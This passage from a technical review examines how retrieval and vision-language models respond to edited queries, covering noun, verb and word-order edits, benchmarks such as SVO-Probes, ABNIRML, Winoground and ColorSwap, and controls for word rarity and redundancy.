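Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, avoided odd sentences by changing the picture instead of the text. Their dataset, SVO-Probes, describes each picture by a subject, a verb and an object. For the triplet girl, lie, grass, the mismatched picture might show a puppy lying on grass (wrong subject), a girl sitting on grass (wrong verb) or a girl lying on a beach (wrong object).

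The researchers took triplets from captions in Conceptual Captions, a large training collection, and used an image search to find matching pictures. Crowdworkers checked that each picture showed its triplet, wrote a sentence for it, and confirmed that the sentence did not fit the mismatched picture. The dataset has 421 verbs and more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs.

The models in this study process the picture and the sentence together, like a cross-encoder, and output a probability that they match. A probability below 0.5 counts as "no match". Hendricks and Nematzadeh preferred this threshold to ranking because a model could score the right picture 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90, which would rank them correctly even though the model had wrongly accepted the second picture.

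The table shows the results for their main model, which closely follows the earlier ViLBERT design. Average accuracy gives equal weight to matching and mismatched pairs. The last column shows the average cosine similarity between the original word and the word for the mismatched picture, measured with older, context-free word vectors.

| What is wrong in the picture | Average accuracy | Mismatches detected | Word similarity |
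|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 67.0% | 39.5% | 0.49 |
| Verb | 60.8% | 27.8% | 0.29 |
| Object | 73.4% | 52.4% | 0.27 |

Every model in the study had the most trouble detecting wrong verbs, regardless of how often the triplets occurred in Conceptual Captions. Hendricks and Nematzadeh also checked whether some replacements changed the meaning more than others. The replacement subjects were closer to the originals than the replacement objects were, which partly explains why wrong subjects were harder to detect than wrong objects. But the verb changes were about as large as the object changes, so word similarity doesn't explain the difficulty with verbs.

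Grammatical role also matters, even when the part of speech is the same. For the 21 nouns that appear in the dataset as both subjects and objects, the main model detected 42.9% of mismatches in the subject and 56.4% in the object, a difference that a single score for nouns would hide.

The detection rates are low partly because the model accepts pairs readily. It accepted 93.8% of the true pairs, but also most of the false ones. A version trained on the smaller, hand-annotated COCO caption collection detected 60.9% of all mismatches, up from 34.8%, but accepted only 75.2% of true pairs. Its detection rate was still lowest for wrong verbs, at 55.5%, compared with 66.0% for wrong subjects and 73.4% for wrong objects.

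Changing the picture instead of the word avoids odd wording but gives less control. A replacement photograph of a girl sitting on grass will usually show a different girl, on different grass, from another angle, so the pictures differ in more than the action the verb describes. The test also measures whether a model notices wrong actions across many pictures, which isn't quite the same as measuring how one word affects a ranking.

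Later papers use SVO-Probes differently. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) hides the verb in a true sentence and checks whether it is among the model's top five predictions. This works for models trained to fill in masked words, but not for CLIP. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) ranks the pairs by cosine similarity. This makes the dataset usable with bi-encoders, but the test can no longer detect a model that gives both pictures high scores.

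### Edits written by language models

A language model can propose a substitute that fits the rest of the sentence, which a WordNet look-up can't guarantee. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) used this approach to find small edits that change a classifier's answer. Lymperaiou and Stamou reject it for their audit because language models are unpredictable and may produce different edits each time. Their matching is repeatable and traceable, but it can produce phrases that don't make sense, such as "two tables on practice".

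Xu, Lamba and colleagues (2024), in *CFE2*, applied language-model edits to search. They start from the change in ranking they want and look for an edit that produces it. Given a query, the top document and a lower-ranked document, they search for a similar query that puts the lower document ahead. The procedure has four steps:

1. A separate model estimates how important each word of the query is to its match with the top document.
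2. The program masks the most important word. A language model then reads the masked query together with the lower document and proposes words for the gap.
3. The search model scores both documents for each proposed query.
4. If no proposal reverses their order, the program masks one more word and tries again. If several do, it keeps the most fluent.

Having a language model replace words in the query reversed the order of two documents in at least 99.8% of cases on five collections of queries and documents. Removing words without replacing them worked in 69% to 89% of cases. The lower document was always one of the four results after the higher one, so the edit only had to overcome a fairly small difference. The language model could also borrow words from the lower document, and using a sentence from that document as the query reversed the order in at least 98.6% of cases.

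These results are therefore weak evidence of how heavily the search model depends on any particular kind of word. Xu and colleagues find individual edits that change a ranking, whereas a part-of-speech test measures the average effect of a fixed kind of edit. A tester could count which parts of speech the successful edits changed, but the count would also depend on the importance model and the language model.

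#### Sentence Smith and edits to meaning graphs

In *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a parser turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, with concepts as points and labelled links that show who does what to whom. A fixed rule changes the graph, and a language model writes a fluent new sentence from the result. Another model then checks whether the new sentence contradicts the original.

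Five rules generate hard negatives from a sentence: negating a concept, swapping two concepts, removing one, replacing one with an antonym and replacing one with a hypernym. For example, swapping the animals in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". This false version is a good hard negative because it shares more words with the original than the true paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" does, so an embedding model that relies on shared words will rate it as the closer match.

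Li and colleagues kept only sentences that the checking model labelled as contradictions with more than 90% confidence, which left 13,193 test items. Two people then checked 200 of these and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the person and the source dataset. They rated the edited sentence less fluent than the original in 34% to 45% of cases, so the graph method still produces some awkward wording. Unlike the 2025 audit with its WordNet edits, though, Li and colleagues measured whether their edits were valid.

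Hypernym edits make up only 5.0% of the final items from one source dataset and 8.2% of those from the other. The contradiction check may have removed many of them, because a broader term usually leaves a sentence true. An exception is changing "Penguins can't fly" to "Birds can't fly", which makes a true statement false. A similar check would have helped the audit separate false hypernym and hyponym edits from harmless ones.

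#### Tests of newer embedding models

Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, also use language models to write difficult examples. They test whether a model ranks the true translation of a sentence above misleading sentences with similar wording. This is close to the retrieval setting of the 2025 audit, but it uses false candidates instead of a false query.

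Neither this test nor *Sentence Smith* sorts its edits by part of speech. The snake and the tiger are nouns, but a rule that chooses concepts at random can also change a verb or an adjective. An overall score from such a test could show that a newer embedding model has trouble with small changes in meaning, but not whether verbs still matter less than nouns. To find out, a tester could label the edited concepts in the *Sentence Smith* data by part of speech and compare the results.

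Researchers also use these edits to train models. *RePair* (2026) collects wrong results that a CLIP-type model ranks highly, uses a language model to confirm that they are wrong, and makes the smallest edit that changes the detail responsible for the error. In a thesis on video retrieval, Lytovka found that training examples written by a language model consistently worked better than those made by rule-based word substitution. As such training spreads, newer models may become more sensitive to a single false word, and scores for encoders trained on ordinary sentence pairs will predict their behavior poorly.

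## Permuting words and testing word order

Permutation changes the order of a query's words but not the words themselves, unlike deletion and substitution. The captions "a dog pulling a boy" and "a boy pulling a dog" contain the same five words, so a model can match each caption to its own photograph only if it is sensitive to word order.

### What each rearrangement destroys

*Sometimes We Want Translationese* (Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), a study of machine translation, defined 16 ways to reorder a sentence. Some swap words within one part of speech, some swap words between two parts of speech, and others ignore grammar. The table shows five rearrangements of the video caption "a guy wearing a red shirt drives a car while talking". The noun swap, the shuffle and the reversal come from Madasu and Lal, and the other two follow rules from Parthasarathi and colleagues.

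| Rearrangement | Result | Destroys | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns swapped | a shirt wearing a red car drives a guy while talking | Who does what, and which object is red | The sequence of parts of speech |
| Verbs swapped | a guy talking a red shirt wearing a car while drives | Which action links which objects | The order of the nouns, and "red shirt" |
| Nouns swapped with nearby verbs | a wearing guy a red drives shirt a talking while car | The grammar | Every word within two places of where it began |
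| All words shuffled | talking red shirt drives while car a guy a wearing a | Most of the order | A few sequences, by chance |
| Reversed | talking while car a drives shirt red a wearing guy a | The direction of every relation | Every pair of neighbours |

A shuffle can preserve some of the original word order. This one keeps "red shirt drives" and "a guy" intact, so a model could still work out that the shirt is red.

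Two tests that both swap nouns can destroy different relations. The 2025 audit moves single nouns and leaves the adjectives in place, so "orange hat" becomes "orange man". One example from Parthasarathi and colleagues moves a whole phrase instead, changing "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" to "Tom said a decent place couldn't find he to live", where "decent" still describes "place". Moving phrases changes only who does what, while moving single nouns also changes which adjective goes with which noun.

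Swapping words within a part of speech requires at least two words of that class. The audit's captions average 0.98 adjectives and 1.22 verbs, so at most 49% can contain two or more adjectives, and at most 61% two or more verbs. Adjective and verb swaps therefore leave many captions unchanged.

### Swaps in the 2025 audit

Lymperaiou and Stamou ran three noun swaps. One swaps singular nouns with each other and plural nouns with each other, one swaps nouns regardless of number, and one swaps singular nouns with plural nouns. The table gives the ACE values for text-to-text retrieval, with medians calculated from the published scores.

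| Words swapped | Range | Median | Encoders scoring 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns of the same number | 0.09 to 1.96 | 0.47 | 2 of 22 |
| Nouns of any number | 0.05 to 1.55 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Singular nouns with plural nouns | 0.08 to 4.12 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Adjectives | 0.10 to 0.59 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Verbs | 0.01 to 6.46 | 0.45 | 7 |

These scores are far below the median of 3.23 for deleting all nouns. Lymperaiou and Stamou conclude that word order hardly affects retrieval when the right words are present. They find the same for CLIP, where noun, verb and adjective swaps all have weak effects in both directions.

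Dividing by the number of edited words makes the noun swaps look weaker than they are. If the test set had 8,000 captions and the swap moved every noun, the median of 0.41 for nouns of any number would mean a drop in R@1 of about 10%, compared with about 14% for deleting every adjective. The drop from swapping nouns is smaller if $n$ excludes nouns that stayed in place, such as the only noun in a caption.

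All 22 encoders score higher for swapping nouns of the same grammatical number than for swapping any nouns, even though the same-number swap is the milder edit. The divisor probably explains this too, since fewer nouns can move when singulars can swap only with singulars.

Lymperaiou and Stamou also take the low scores for exchanging singulars with plurals as a sign that the encoders are partly insensitive to number, perhaps because "cat" and "cats" share a token. Their example doesn't support this. It turns the caption about the man in the orange hat into "the ears with pierced man is wearing hat and an orange glasses", where each noun changes position but keeps its form. The edit therefore tests word order again, whereas a test of number would change "man" to "men".

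The verb scores are harder to interpret. The encoder trained on Google searches has the highest, 6.46, but scores only 1.86 for deleting all the verbs. Swapping verbs within a caption moves at least two. With 8,000 captions, a score of 6.25 would therefore mean that every edited caption lost first place, assuming those captions started with the average success rate. An edit that keeps all the words is unlikely to do that much damage. The test set may have been smaller, or this encoder may have been tested with different edits.

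The second explanation has some support. The next highest verb scores, 4.52 and 2.52, belong to the two RoBERTa encoders trained on the STS similarity benchmark. All three encoders were also outliers in the substitution tests.

### Shuffled and reversed video captions

Madasu and Lal report the following average falls in R@1 for their video-retrieval models.

| Edit | MSRVTT | DiDeMo | MSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
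| All words shuffled | 6.3% | 5.5% | |
| All words reversed | 9.1% | 5.0% | |
| Objects swapped | 5.5% | | 3.6% |

As with their results for replaced verbs, these percentages could be points of R@1 or shares of the original score. If they are points, shuffling the MSRVTT captions lowers R@1 about as much as deleting their verbs, which lowers the average by 5.8 points. If they are shares, shuffling lowers R@1 by only about 2.4 points.

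Swapping the objects in a caption lowers performance on MSRVTT nearly as much as shuffling the entire caption, although the swap leaves the grammar mostly intact. Broken grammar therefore seems to add little to the drop.

Reversing captions did more harm than shuffling them on MSRVTT, which surprised Madasu and Lal because they regard a reversed caption as preserving the order of objects and actions. However, reversal preserves only which words are next to each other. Ignoring the small words, "guy wearing shirt" becomes "shirt wearing guy", so a model that uses left-to-right order to assign roles will get them backwards. On DiDeMo, reversal did slightly less harm than shuffling, so the pattern may not be general.

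They conclude that the models treat a caption as a bag of words, meaning an unordered collection.

### The bag-of-words claim and mean pooling

Taken strictly, the claim is that reordering a text never changes its vector. This holds for an encoder that averages context-free word vectors. If $e(w_i)$ is the vector of the $i$-th word and $\pi$ is any reordering, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_{\pi(i)}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(w_i)$$

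because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The encoders in the audit average contextual vectors, so the equation doesn't apply to them. A weaker claim remains possible, that reordering changes their sentence vectors too little to matter.

Lymperaiou and Stamou give two possible reasons for this, neither of which they tested. First, a sentence encoder processes all the words at once instead of from left to right. Second, mean pooling smooths out what remains of the order, so two arrangements of the same words get nearly identical vectors.

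*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) partly tests the effect of word order by comparing texts with versions cut into blocks of 8, 4, 2 or 1 words and shuffled. For the averaged contextual vectors of the language model T5, cosine similarity with the original text fell from 0.906 with eight-word blocks to 0.729 with single words. For BERT, it fell from 0.890 to 0.724. For T5's context-free token vectors, it stayed near 0.90 at every block size. Averaging contextual vectors therefore doesn't erase information about word order.

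The same study found that the averaged vectors of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed less than those of BERT and T5. GPT-2 processes text strictly from left to right, so under the audit's first explanation it should have been among the most sensitive. But cosine changes are hard to compare across models, and none of these four had the extra training on sentence pairs that turns a language model into a sentence encoder.

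Noun swaps also have little effect on CLIP, which doesn't use mean pooling, and this is further evidence against the pooling explanation. The cause is more likely to be something that CLIP and the sentence encoders share, such as the kind of training or the design of the test.

Ignoring word order is sometimes acceptable. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that translation systems tended to translate scrambled sentences as if the words were in their normal order. They call this robustness and contrast it with faithfulness to the input. Robustness probably helps someone who types "shirt red guy car" into a video search, but a search for "man bites dog" needs faithfulness because the same words in another order describe a different event.

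### Why the right answer can stay first

A correct candidate can lose first place only if another candidate overtakes it. Suppose that a collection contains photograph A, in which a dog pulls a boy, and photograph B, in which a dog sleeps beside a boy. A model gives these invented similarity scores:

| Query | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a dog pulling a boy | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| a boy pulling a dog | 0.60 | 0.49 |

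The swap lowers the similarity with A by 0.12 and halves A's lead over B, from 0.22 to 0.11, so the model's scores clearly depend on word order. But A still ranks first, so R@1 doesn't change and the ACE is 0. A strict bag-of-words model would score A at 0.72 and B at 0.50 for both queries, which gives the same R@1 and ACE.

Suppose the candidate set also includes photograph C, in which a boy pulls a dog. The order-sensitive model might give C a similarity of 0.61 with the original caption and 0.71 with the swapped one. C then ranks above A after the swap, and R@1 falls. The bag-of-words model must give C the same score both times, perhaps 0.70, so A stays first. R@1 distinguishes the two models only when C is in the candidate set.

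The audit's candidates are photographs of everyday life, and presumably none shows a hat wearing ears. Its low scores for noun swaps are therefore expected whether or not the encoders register word order. The same is true of the shuffled video captions, because no other video matches the shuffled words better than the original video does. A small fall in R@1 therefore isn't evidence that a model ignores word order, although a large fall would have been evidence that it uses it.

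A tester who can read the similarity scores could report how far the swap lowers them. A tester without that access could have the model rank the edited text against its original, or add candidates that fit the edited text.

### ABNIRML: shuffled documents against their originals

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, took the first approach. They studied rankers for document search, and they edited the documents instead of the queries. For a query $q$, an original document $d$ and an edited version $d'$, the ranker produces two relevance scores, $R(q,d)$ and $R(q,d')$. The effect of the edit is

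$$\text{eff} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } R(q,d') - R(q,d) > \delta \\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d') - R(q,d) < -\delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test score is the average effect over all pairs. It ranges from −1, when the model always ranks the original higher, to +1, when it always ranks the edited version higher.

The threshold $\delta$ screens out changes too small to affect a ranking. The researchers set it separately for each ranker because rankers score on different scales. They measured the gaps between neighbouring scores in the top ten results for each of a large set of queries, and set $\delta$ to the median gap. A difference larger than $\delta$ would therefore be enough to reverse two neighbouring results about half the time.

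As in the red-and-green example, an average near 0 can hide opposite effects. When the researchers replaced relevant documents with the text of the query, the ranker EPIC's average score was +0.08. EPIC preferred the replacement in 1,321 of 2,501 cases and the original in 1,129, and was indifferent in only 51.

*ABNIRML* builds its pairs of texts in three ways. "Measure and match" tests pair real documents that differ in one property, such as how often they contain the query's words, but match in another, such as length. Text-manipulation tests pair a document with an automatically edited version of it. Dataset-transfer tests take pairs from other collections, such as sentences before and after a fluent speaker corrected them. Testing word order requires text manipulation because two natural documents rarely contain the same words in a different order.

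The text-manipulation tests used about 9,260 query-document pairs from 43 queries. The table shows scores for BM25, a traditional formula that counts matching words, and for three neural rankers.

| Edit to the document | BM25 | EPIC | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.34 | −0.67 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
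| Prepositions shuffled | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.61 |
| Word endings removed | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.59 |
| Function words and punctuation removed | 0.00 | −0.94 | +0.18 | −0.83 |

BM25 ignores word order, so its test scores of zero are a useful check on the method. The neural rankers usually score a shuffled document lower than the original, and most of the effect comes from the order of words within sentences. Shuffling also matters more for relevant documents, for which BERT's test score is −0.66, compared with −0.28 for the rest.

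MacAvaney and colleagues infer from the preposition result that T5 uses the relations between words. But removing word endings without changing the word order gives T5 almost the same score, so T5 may be sensitive to many kinds of unnatural wording. Fluency could also explain part of the shuffling effect, because all three neural rankers slightly preferred corrected sentences to uncorrected ones in the dataset-transfer tests, with scores of +0.10 to +0.19.

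#### One language model in two rankers

EPIC and the BERT ranker both start from base-size BERT, and the researchers trained both on the same collection of questions and passages. But the BERT ranker is a cross-encoder, while EPIC works like a bi-encoder, and its vectors have one entry per item in BERT's vocabulary.

Shuffling affects EPIC more than the cross-encoder (−0.82 versus −0.38), the opposite of what we would expect if separate encoding erased word order. A ranker's sensitivity to word order therefore can't be inferred from the language model inside it, and results from one BERT-based encoder may not apply to others.

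The comparison is limited because the score records how often the original wins by more than $\delta$ but not by how much, and $\delta$ differs between the rankers. The comparison also uses only one trained copy of each ranker. In the journal version of *ABNIRML*, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022) report that some characteristics vary between rankers with the same language model and that others can arise from random variation in training.

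Shuffling entire documents is also a much cruder edit than swapping two nouns. A ranker could rank natural text above scrambled text and still fail to distinguish "the dog pulls the boy" from "the boy pulls the dog."

### Hard negatives: Winoground and ColorSwap

Winoground, a 2022 benchmark by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether a model can distinguish captions that contain the same words in a different order. Each item has two such captions and a picture for each, so each picture is a hard negative for the other caption.

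*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) uses the same format for colours alone. One caption might describe someone holding a yellow umbrella and wearing a white dress, and its partner would exchange the two colours. The dataset has 1,000 such items, 300 of them kept for testing. Image generators produced the pictures, and human annotators checked them. Because every edit exchanges colour words, *ColorSwap* is close to an adjective swap in which the swapped caption also has a matching picture.

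With captions $c_1, c_2$ and matching pictures $p_1, p_2$, a model produces four similarity scores $s(c,p)$. It earns the text point if it picks the right caption for both pictures:

$$s(c_1,p_1) > s(c_2,p_1) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_2,p_2) > s(c_1,p_2)$$

It earns the image point if it picks the right picture for both captions:

$$s(c_1,p_1) > s(c_1,p_2) \quad \text{and} \quad s(c_2,p_2) > s(c_2,p_1)$$

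A model gets the group point only if all four inequalities hold, which means both correct pairs outscore both false ones. With four unrelated random scores, this would happen one time in six.

| Model on *ColorSwap* | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 35.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP | 61.7% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| BLIP, separate vectors | 75.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
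| BLIP, joint reading | 94.7% | 89.0% | 87.3% |

CLIP's image score is below chance, as one should expect from a model that is barely sensitive to word order. Such a model gives the two captions nearly the same score for any picture. If one picture fits the shared words slightly better, the model picks it for both captions, which counts as a failure on the image score. This advantage cancels out when the model compares two captions for a single picture, so it doesn't lower the text score in the same way. CLIP's text score is above chance, so its text encoder is not a strict bag of words.

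On Winoground, which rearranges words in more varied ways, Burapacheep and colleagues measured group scores of 9.0% for CLIP, 12.8% for BLIP with separate vectors for caption and picture, and 20.3% for BLIP when it processes the two together. Joint processing helps on both benchmarks. This is consistent with the *ABNIRML* result, where the cross-encoder reacted less often to shuffling, because these benchmarks test whether a model matches the right words to the right objects, not just whether it reacts to a change in the text.

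These scores date from early 2024, and the models are from 2021 to 2023. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures, reached a group score of 72% on *ColorSwap*. Newer models of that type have since replaced it, so its errors are no guide to theirs.

#### What a little training changes

Burapacheep and colleagues then trained CLIP further on the 700 *ColorSwap* items they had set aside (1,400 picture-caption pairs). CLIP's group score rose from 11.7% to 63.0%, and the score of BLIP with separate vectors rose from 51.0% to 79.7%.

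The architecture didn't change, so a bi-encoder can represent which colour belongs to which object, and CLIP's original training must be a large part of the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), who studied why such models behave like bags of words, attribute the weakness to the training task. The false captions in a training batch rarely reorder the words of the true one, so CLIP can succeed in training without learning word order. The audit's candidate set has the same gap as CLIP's training data.

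However, learning to attach colours to objects did not teach the models to handle other rearrangements. CLIP's group score on Winoground fell from 9.0% to 6.3%, and the score of BLIP with separate vectors rose only from 12.8% to 13.3%. The training and test pictures also came from the same image generators, which may have contributed to the improvement.

### ARO, SugarCrepe and captions that give themselves away

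Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built ARO (attribution, relation and order), a much larger benchmark than Winoground. Each picture comes with its true caption and one or more false captions made by rearranging the true one. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the false caption is "the grass is eating the horse".

A false caption of this kind is a hard negative, but it has no picture of its own, so a model can sometimes reject it from the text alone. A caption in which grass eats a horse, for example, is implausible whatever the picture shows. SugarCrepe, another 2023 benchmark, showed that language models given no pictures could pick out many of the false captions in earlier benchmarks because the sentences were implausible or ungrammatical. SugarCrepe therefore uses a language model to write more natural false captions and filters them so that plausibility alone no longer reveals the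 answer.

Winoground and ColorSwap block the shortcut differently, because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. A model that scored captions by plausibility alone would choose the same caption for both pictures, so it would never get the text point, which requires the right caption for each.

Most of the audit's noun swaps would make poor hard negatives by this standard. For example, "The hat with pierced glasses is wearing ears and an orange man" is easy to reject without looking at the picture. Swaps such as "a boy pulling a dog" are harder to find, but they test whether a model assigns the roles correctly.

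### Embedding models built on large language models

Many newer embedding models are adapted from large language models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B (July 2025) and Linq-Embed-Mistral (May 2024) among those that use the last token's vector to represent the whole text. The audit's explanation, mean pooling, can't apply to these models, so any insensitivity to word order in them would need another cause.

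There is little direct evidence on such models, and some of it is anecdotal. Jina AI, which develops embedding models, reports that its jina-embeddings-v3 gives "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "the Germany Berlin is capital of" a cosine similarity of 0.9295. Judging whether that is high requires the model's scores for a paraphrase and for an unrelated sentence. The scrambled words also have only one sensible reading, so giving them nearly the same vector is arguably correct. "Boy dog pulling a a" would be a better test, because either the boy or the dog could be doing the pulling.

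*ReverseEOL* (2026) contains indirect evidence that word order affects the embeddings of large language models. It combines the embedding of a text with the embedding of the same text in reverse, using models that process text left to right, without further training. Adding the reversed copy improved results on sentence-similarity tasks clearly more than adding a randomly shuffled copy did. If word order had no effect on the embeddings, both copies would have had the same embedding as the original and added no information. The result doesn't show whether the embeddings distinguish who does what.

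*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from comparing the internal representations of pairs of sentences. The representations were more similar for two sentences with opposite meanings but the same syntax than for two with the same meaning but different syntax. By this pattern, "the dog chased the boy" would be closer to "the boy chased the dog" than to "the boy was chased by the dog".

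These models are sensitive to word order, since the active and passive sentences differ mainly in their order and a few small words. They give more weight to the sentence's pattern than to the roles within it. Swapping nouns keeps the pattern but fully shuffling the words destroys it, so such a model could react strongly to a shuffle and hardly at all to a swap. Testers who use only shuffled text would then overestimate how well the model represents who did what.

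The representations in that study come from general language models. Training for retrieval could change the result, much as a few hundred examples changed how CLIP handles colours. None of these studies swaps nouns in the input of a trained embedding model such as Qwen3-Embedding. A direct test would give the model a caption, a paraphrase with different syntax, and a plausible sentence made by swapping the caption's nouns while keeping its syntax. It would then check whether the model places the caption closer to the paraphrase or to the swapped sentence.

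## Controls that separate grammar from word content, rarity and chance

Deleting the nouns from a caption also removes most of the words that distinguish it from other captions, because a noun like "pavement" appears in few captions while a preposition like "on" appears in thousands. A large fall in R@1 could therefore mean that the model gives special weight to nouns, or only that it gives weight to rare words of any class.

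### Rare words and a system without grammar

Search engineers measure rarity with inverse document frequency (IDF). *Comparing Lexical and Semantic Vector Search Methods When Classifying Medical Documents* (2025) gives the usual definition. If $N_w$ of the $N$ texts in a collection contain the word $w$, then

$$\text{IDF}(w) = \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 captions contain "on" and 50 contain "pavement". With natural logarithms, the IDF of "on" is log(3.33), or 1.20, and that of "pavement" is log(200), or 5.30.

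BM25, the traditional word-matching formula, combines each query word's IDF with how often the word occurs in the candidate and with the candidate's length (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*). Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. When every shared word occurs once and all candidates have the same length, the score is essentially the sum of the shared words' IDFs.

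For the query "two dogs running on pavement", the correct candidate is A, "two dogs play on pavement", and candidate B is "two men running on sand". Suppose the IDFs of "two", "dogs" and "running" are 1.61, 3.00 and 2.66.

| Query | A (correct) | B | Rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.11 | 5.47 | 1 |
| Nouns deleted | 2.81 | 5.47 | 2 |
| Verb deleted | 11.11 | 2.81 | 1 |
| Preposition deleted | 9.91 | 4.27 | 1 |

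BM25 has no information about parts of speech, but an auditor who saw only these rankings would conclude that it relies on nouns and hardly uses verbs or prepositions.

Rarity is only part of the reason, because a word helps BM25 only if the correct candidate repeats it. Here, A has "play" where the query has "running". People who describe the same photograph probably agree more often on the objects in it than on the verb for the action. If so, BM25 would favour nouns even over equally rare verbs.

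There is evidence that neural encoders favour rare words, even though they don't count matching words. In *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how much each word contributed to the sentence vector in nine encoders and compared this with the word's information gain. Information gain is how much a word's presence changes the expected frequencies of the other words in the sentence, and it is usually higher for rarer words.

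On 3,000 sentences, information gain explained 22% to 32% of the variation in the contributions. For eight of the nine encoders, this was at least 21 percentage points more than for the same language model before it was trained as a sentence encoder. For the ninth, Sentence-BERT with mean pooling, the figure barely changed, although the contributions rose about twice as steeply with information gain after training.

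Rarity is therefore a serious rival explanation for the noun results, though it leaves at least two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Kurita and colleagues left the effect of part of speech to future work and did not test any encoders built for search. Lu and colleagues studied a cross-encoder built for search. In one of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, the attention to each query token had a correlation of 0.878 with the token's IDF.

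Nouns are also more likely than other words to be concrete, meaning that they name things people can see or touch. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that CLIP is more likely to accept a wrong text if that text contains more concrete words than the right one. If a test matches nouns and verbs only for rarity, an effect of concreteness could still look like an effect of grammar.

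### Redundant words and divided credit

Deleting one word at a time can miss a dependence completely. Suppose a caption contains "skier" and "snow", and either word is enough to rank the right photograph first. The photograph stays first when either word is deleted, but drops in rank when both are.

Conversely, a model may need both "orange" and "hat" if other photographs show orange shirts and black hats. Deleting either word then drops the right photograph from first place. In the table, 1 means that the right photograph ranks first.

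| Pair of words | Both present | Only one present | Neither present | Sum of the two single-deletion effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "skier", "snow" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "orange", "hat" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each pair as a whole is worth 1 in both rows, but the single deletions add up to 0 for one pair and 2 for the other. Auditors still use single deletions. *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure* (2026), for example, scores each token in a query by deleting it alone and comparing the new query vector with the original. Two tokens that carry the same information could both receive low scores.

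Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit among the words so that the shares add up to the total. The calculation starts with no words, adds them one by one, and records how much each word improves the result. A word's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders. If "skier" is added first, it contributes 1 and "snow" contributes 0. If "snow" is added first, the contributions are reversed, so each word gets ½.

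For a set $W$ of $n$ words, let $v(S)$ be the outcome when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq W \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

"Orange" and "hat" also get ½ each, because whichever arrives last contributes everything. Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish two words that can replace each other from two words that need each other. The interaction between them can:

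$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

It is −1 for "skier" and "snow" and +1 for "orange" and "hat".

A 12-word caption has 4,096 subsets of words, which is a lot to run for every query. Treating each of the four parts of speech as one unit reduces this to 16. Many of these would still be strings that nobody would write, so Shapley values also have the problem of unnatural inputs. Kurita and colleagues used a Shapley-based method called SHAP but put its results in an appendix because other researchers often consider the method unreliable.

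### Four matched controls

A matched control is an edit of the same size that doesn't change the feature being tested. No single control rules out every rival explanation, so testing whether a model relies on nouns takes several comparisons.

| Comparison | Example | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an equal number of random words that aren't nouns | Delete "two" and "on" instead of "dogs" and "pavement" | Any loss of that many words does the damage |
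| Delete words of equal rarity from another class | Delete a verb with the same IDF as the noun | The model favours rare words of any class |
| Replace nouns with synonyms | "Pavement" becomes "sidewalk" | Any change of wording does the damage |
| Make the same edits to BM25's queries | Delete the nouns and rank with BM25 | The captions would produce the pattern in any word-matching system |

The random deletions are the easiest control to run but the weakest. Most words in a caption that aren't nouns are common ones such as "a" and "in", so if deleting them does less harm than deleting nouns, the reason could still be that nouns are rarer.

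Matching words by frequency rules out rarity as an explanation, but only where the word classes overlap in frequency. A common noun such as "man" may have a verb of similar frequency. Hardly any preposition is as rare as "pavement", so a test can't compare typical nouns with typical prepositions at equal rarity.

Control synonyms have to be about as common as the words they replace, or they introduce a difference in rarity. If a synonym lowers R@1 as much as a false noun does, the model is reacting to the change in wording rather than to the false information.

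If BM25 produces the same pattern as the encoder, the pattern is not evidence that the encoder is sensitive to grammar, because BM25 produces it without using grammar. The encoder may still work differently from BM25.

Lymperaiou and Stamou report none of these four comparisons in the 2025 audit, and neither do Madasu and Lal in *ICSVR*, their study of video retrieval. The audit's hypernym edits, which replace a word with a broader term, come closest to a synonym control, but they also remove detail. Madasu and Lal delete all words except nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs in one test, but this isn't a random-word control because the deleted words aren't matched in number or rarity to those deleted in the other tests.

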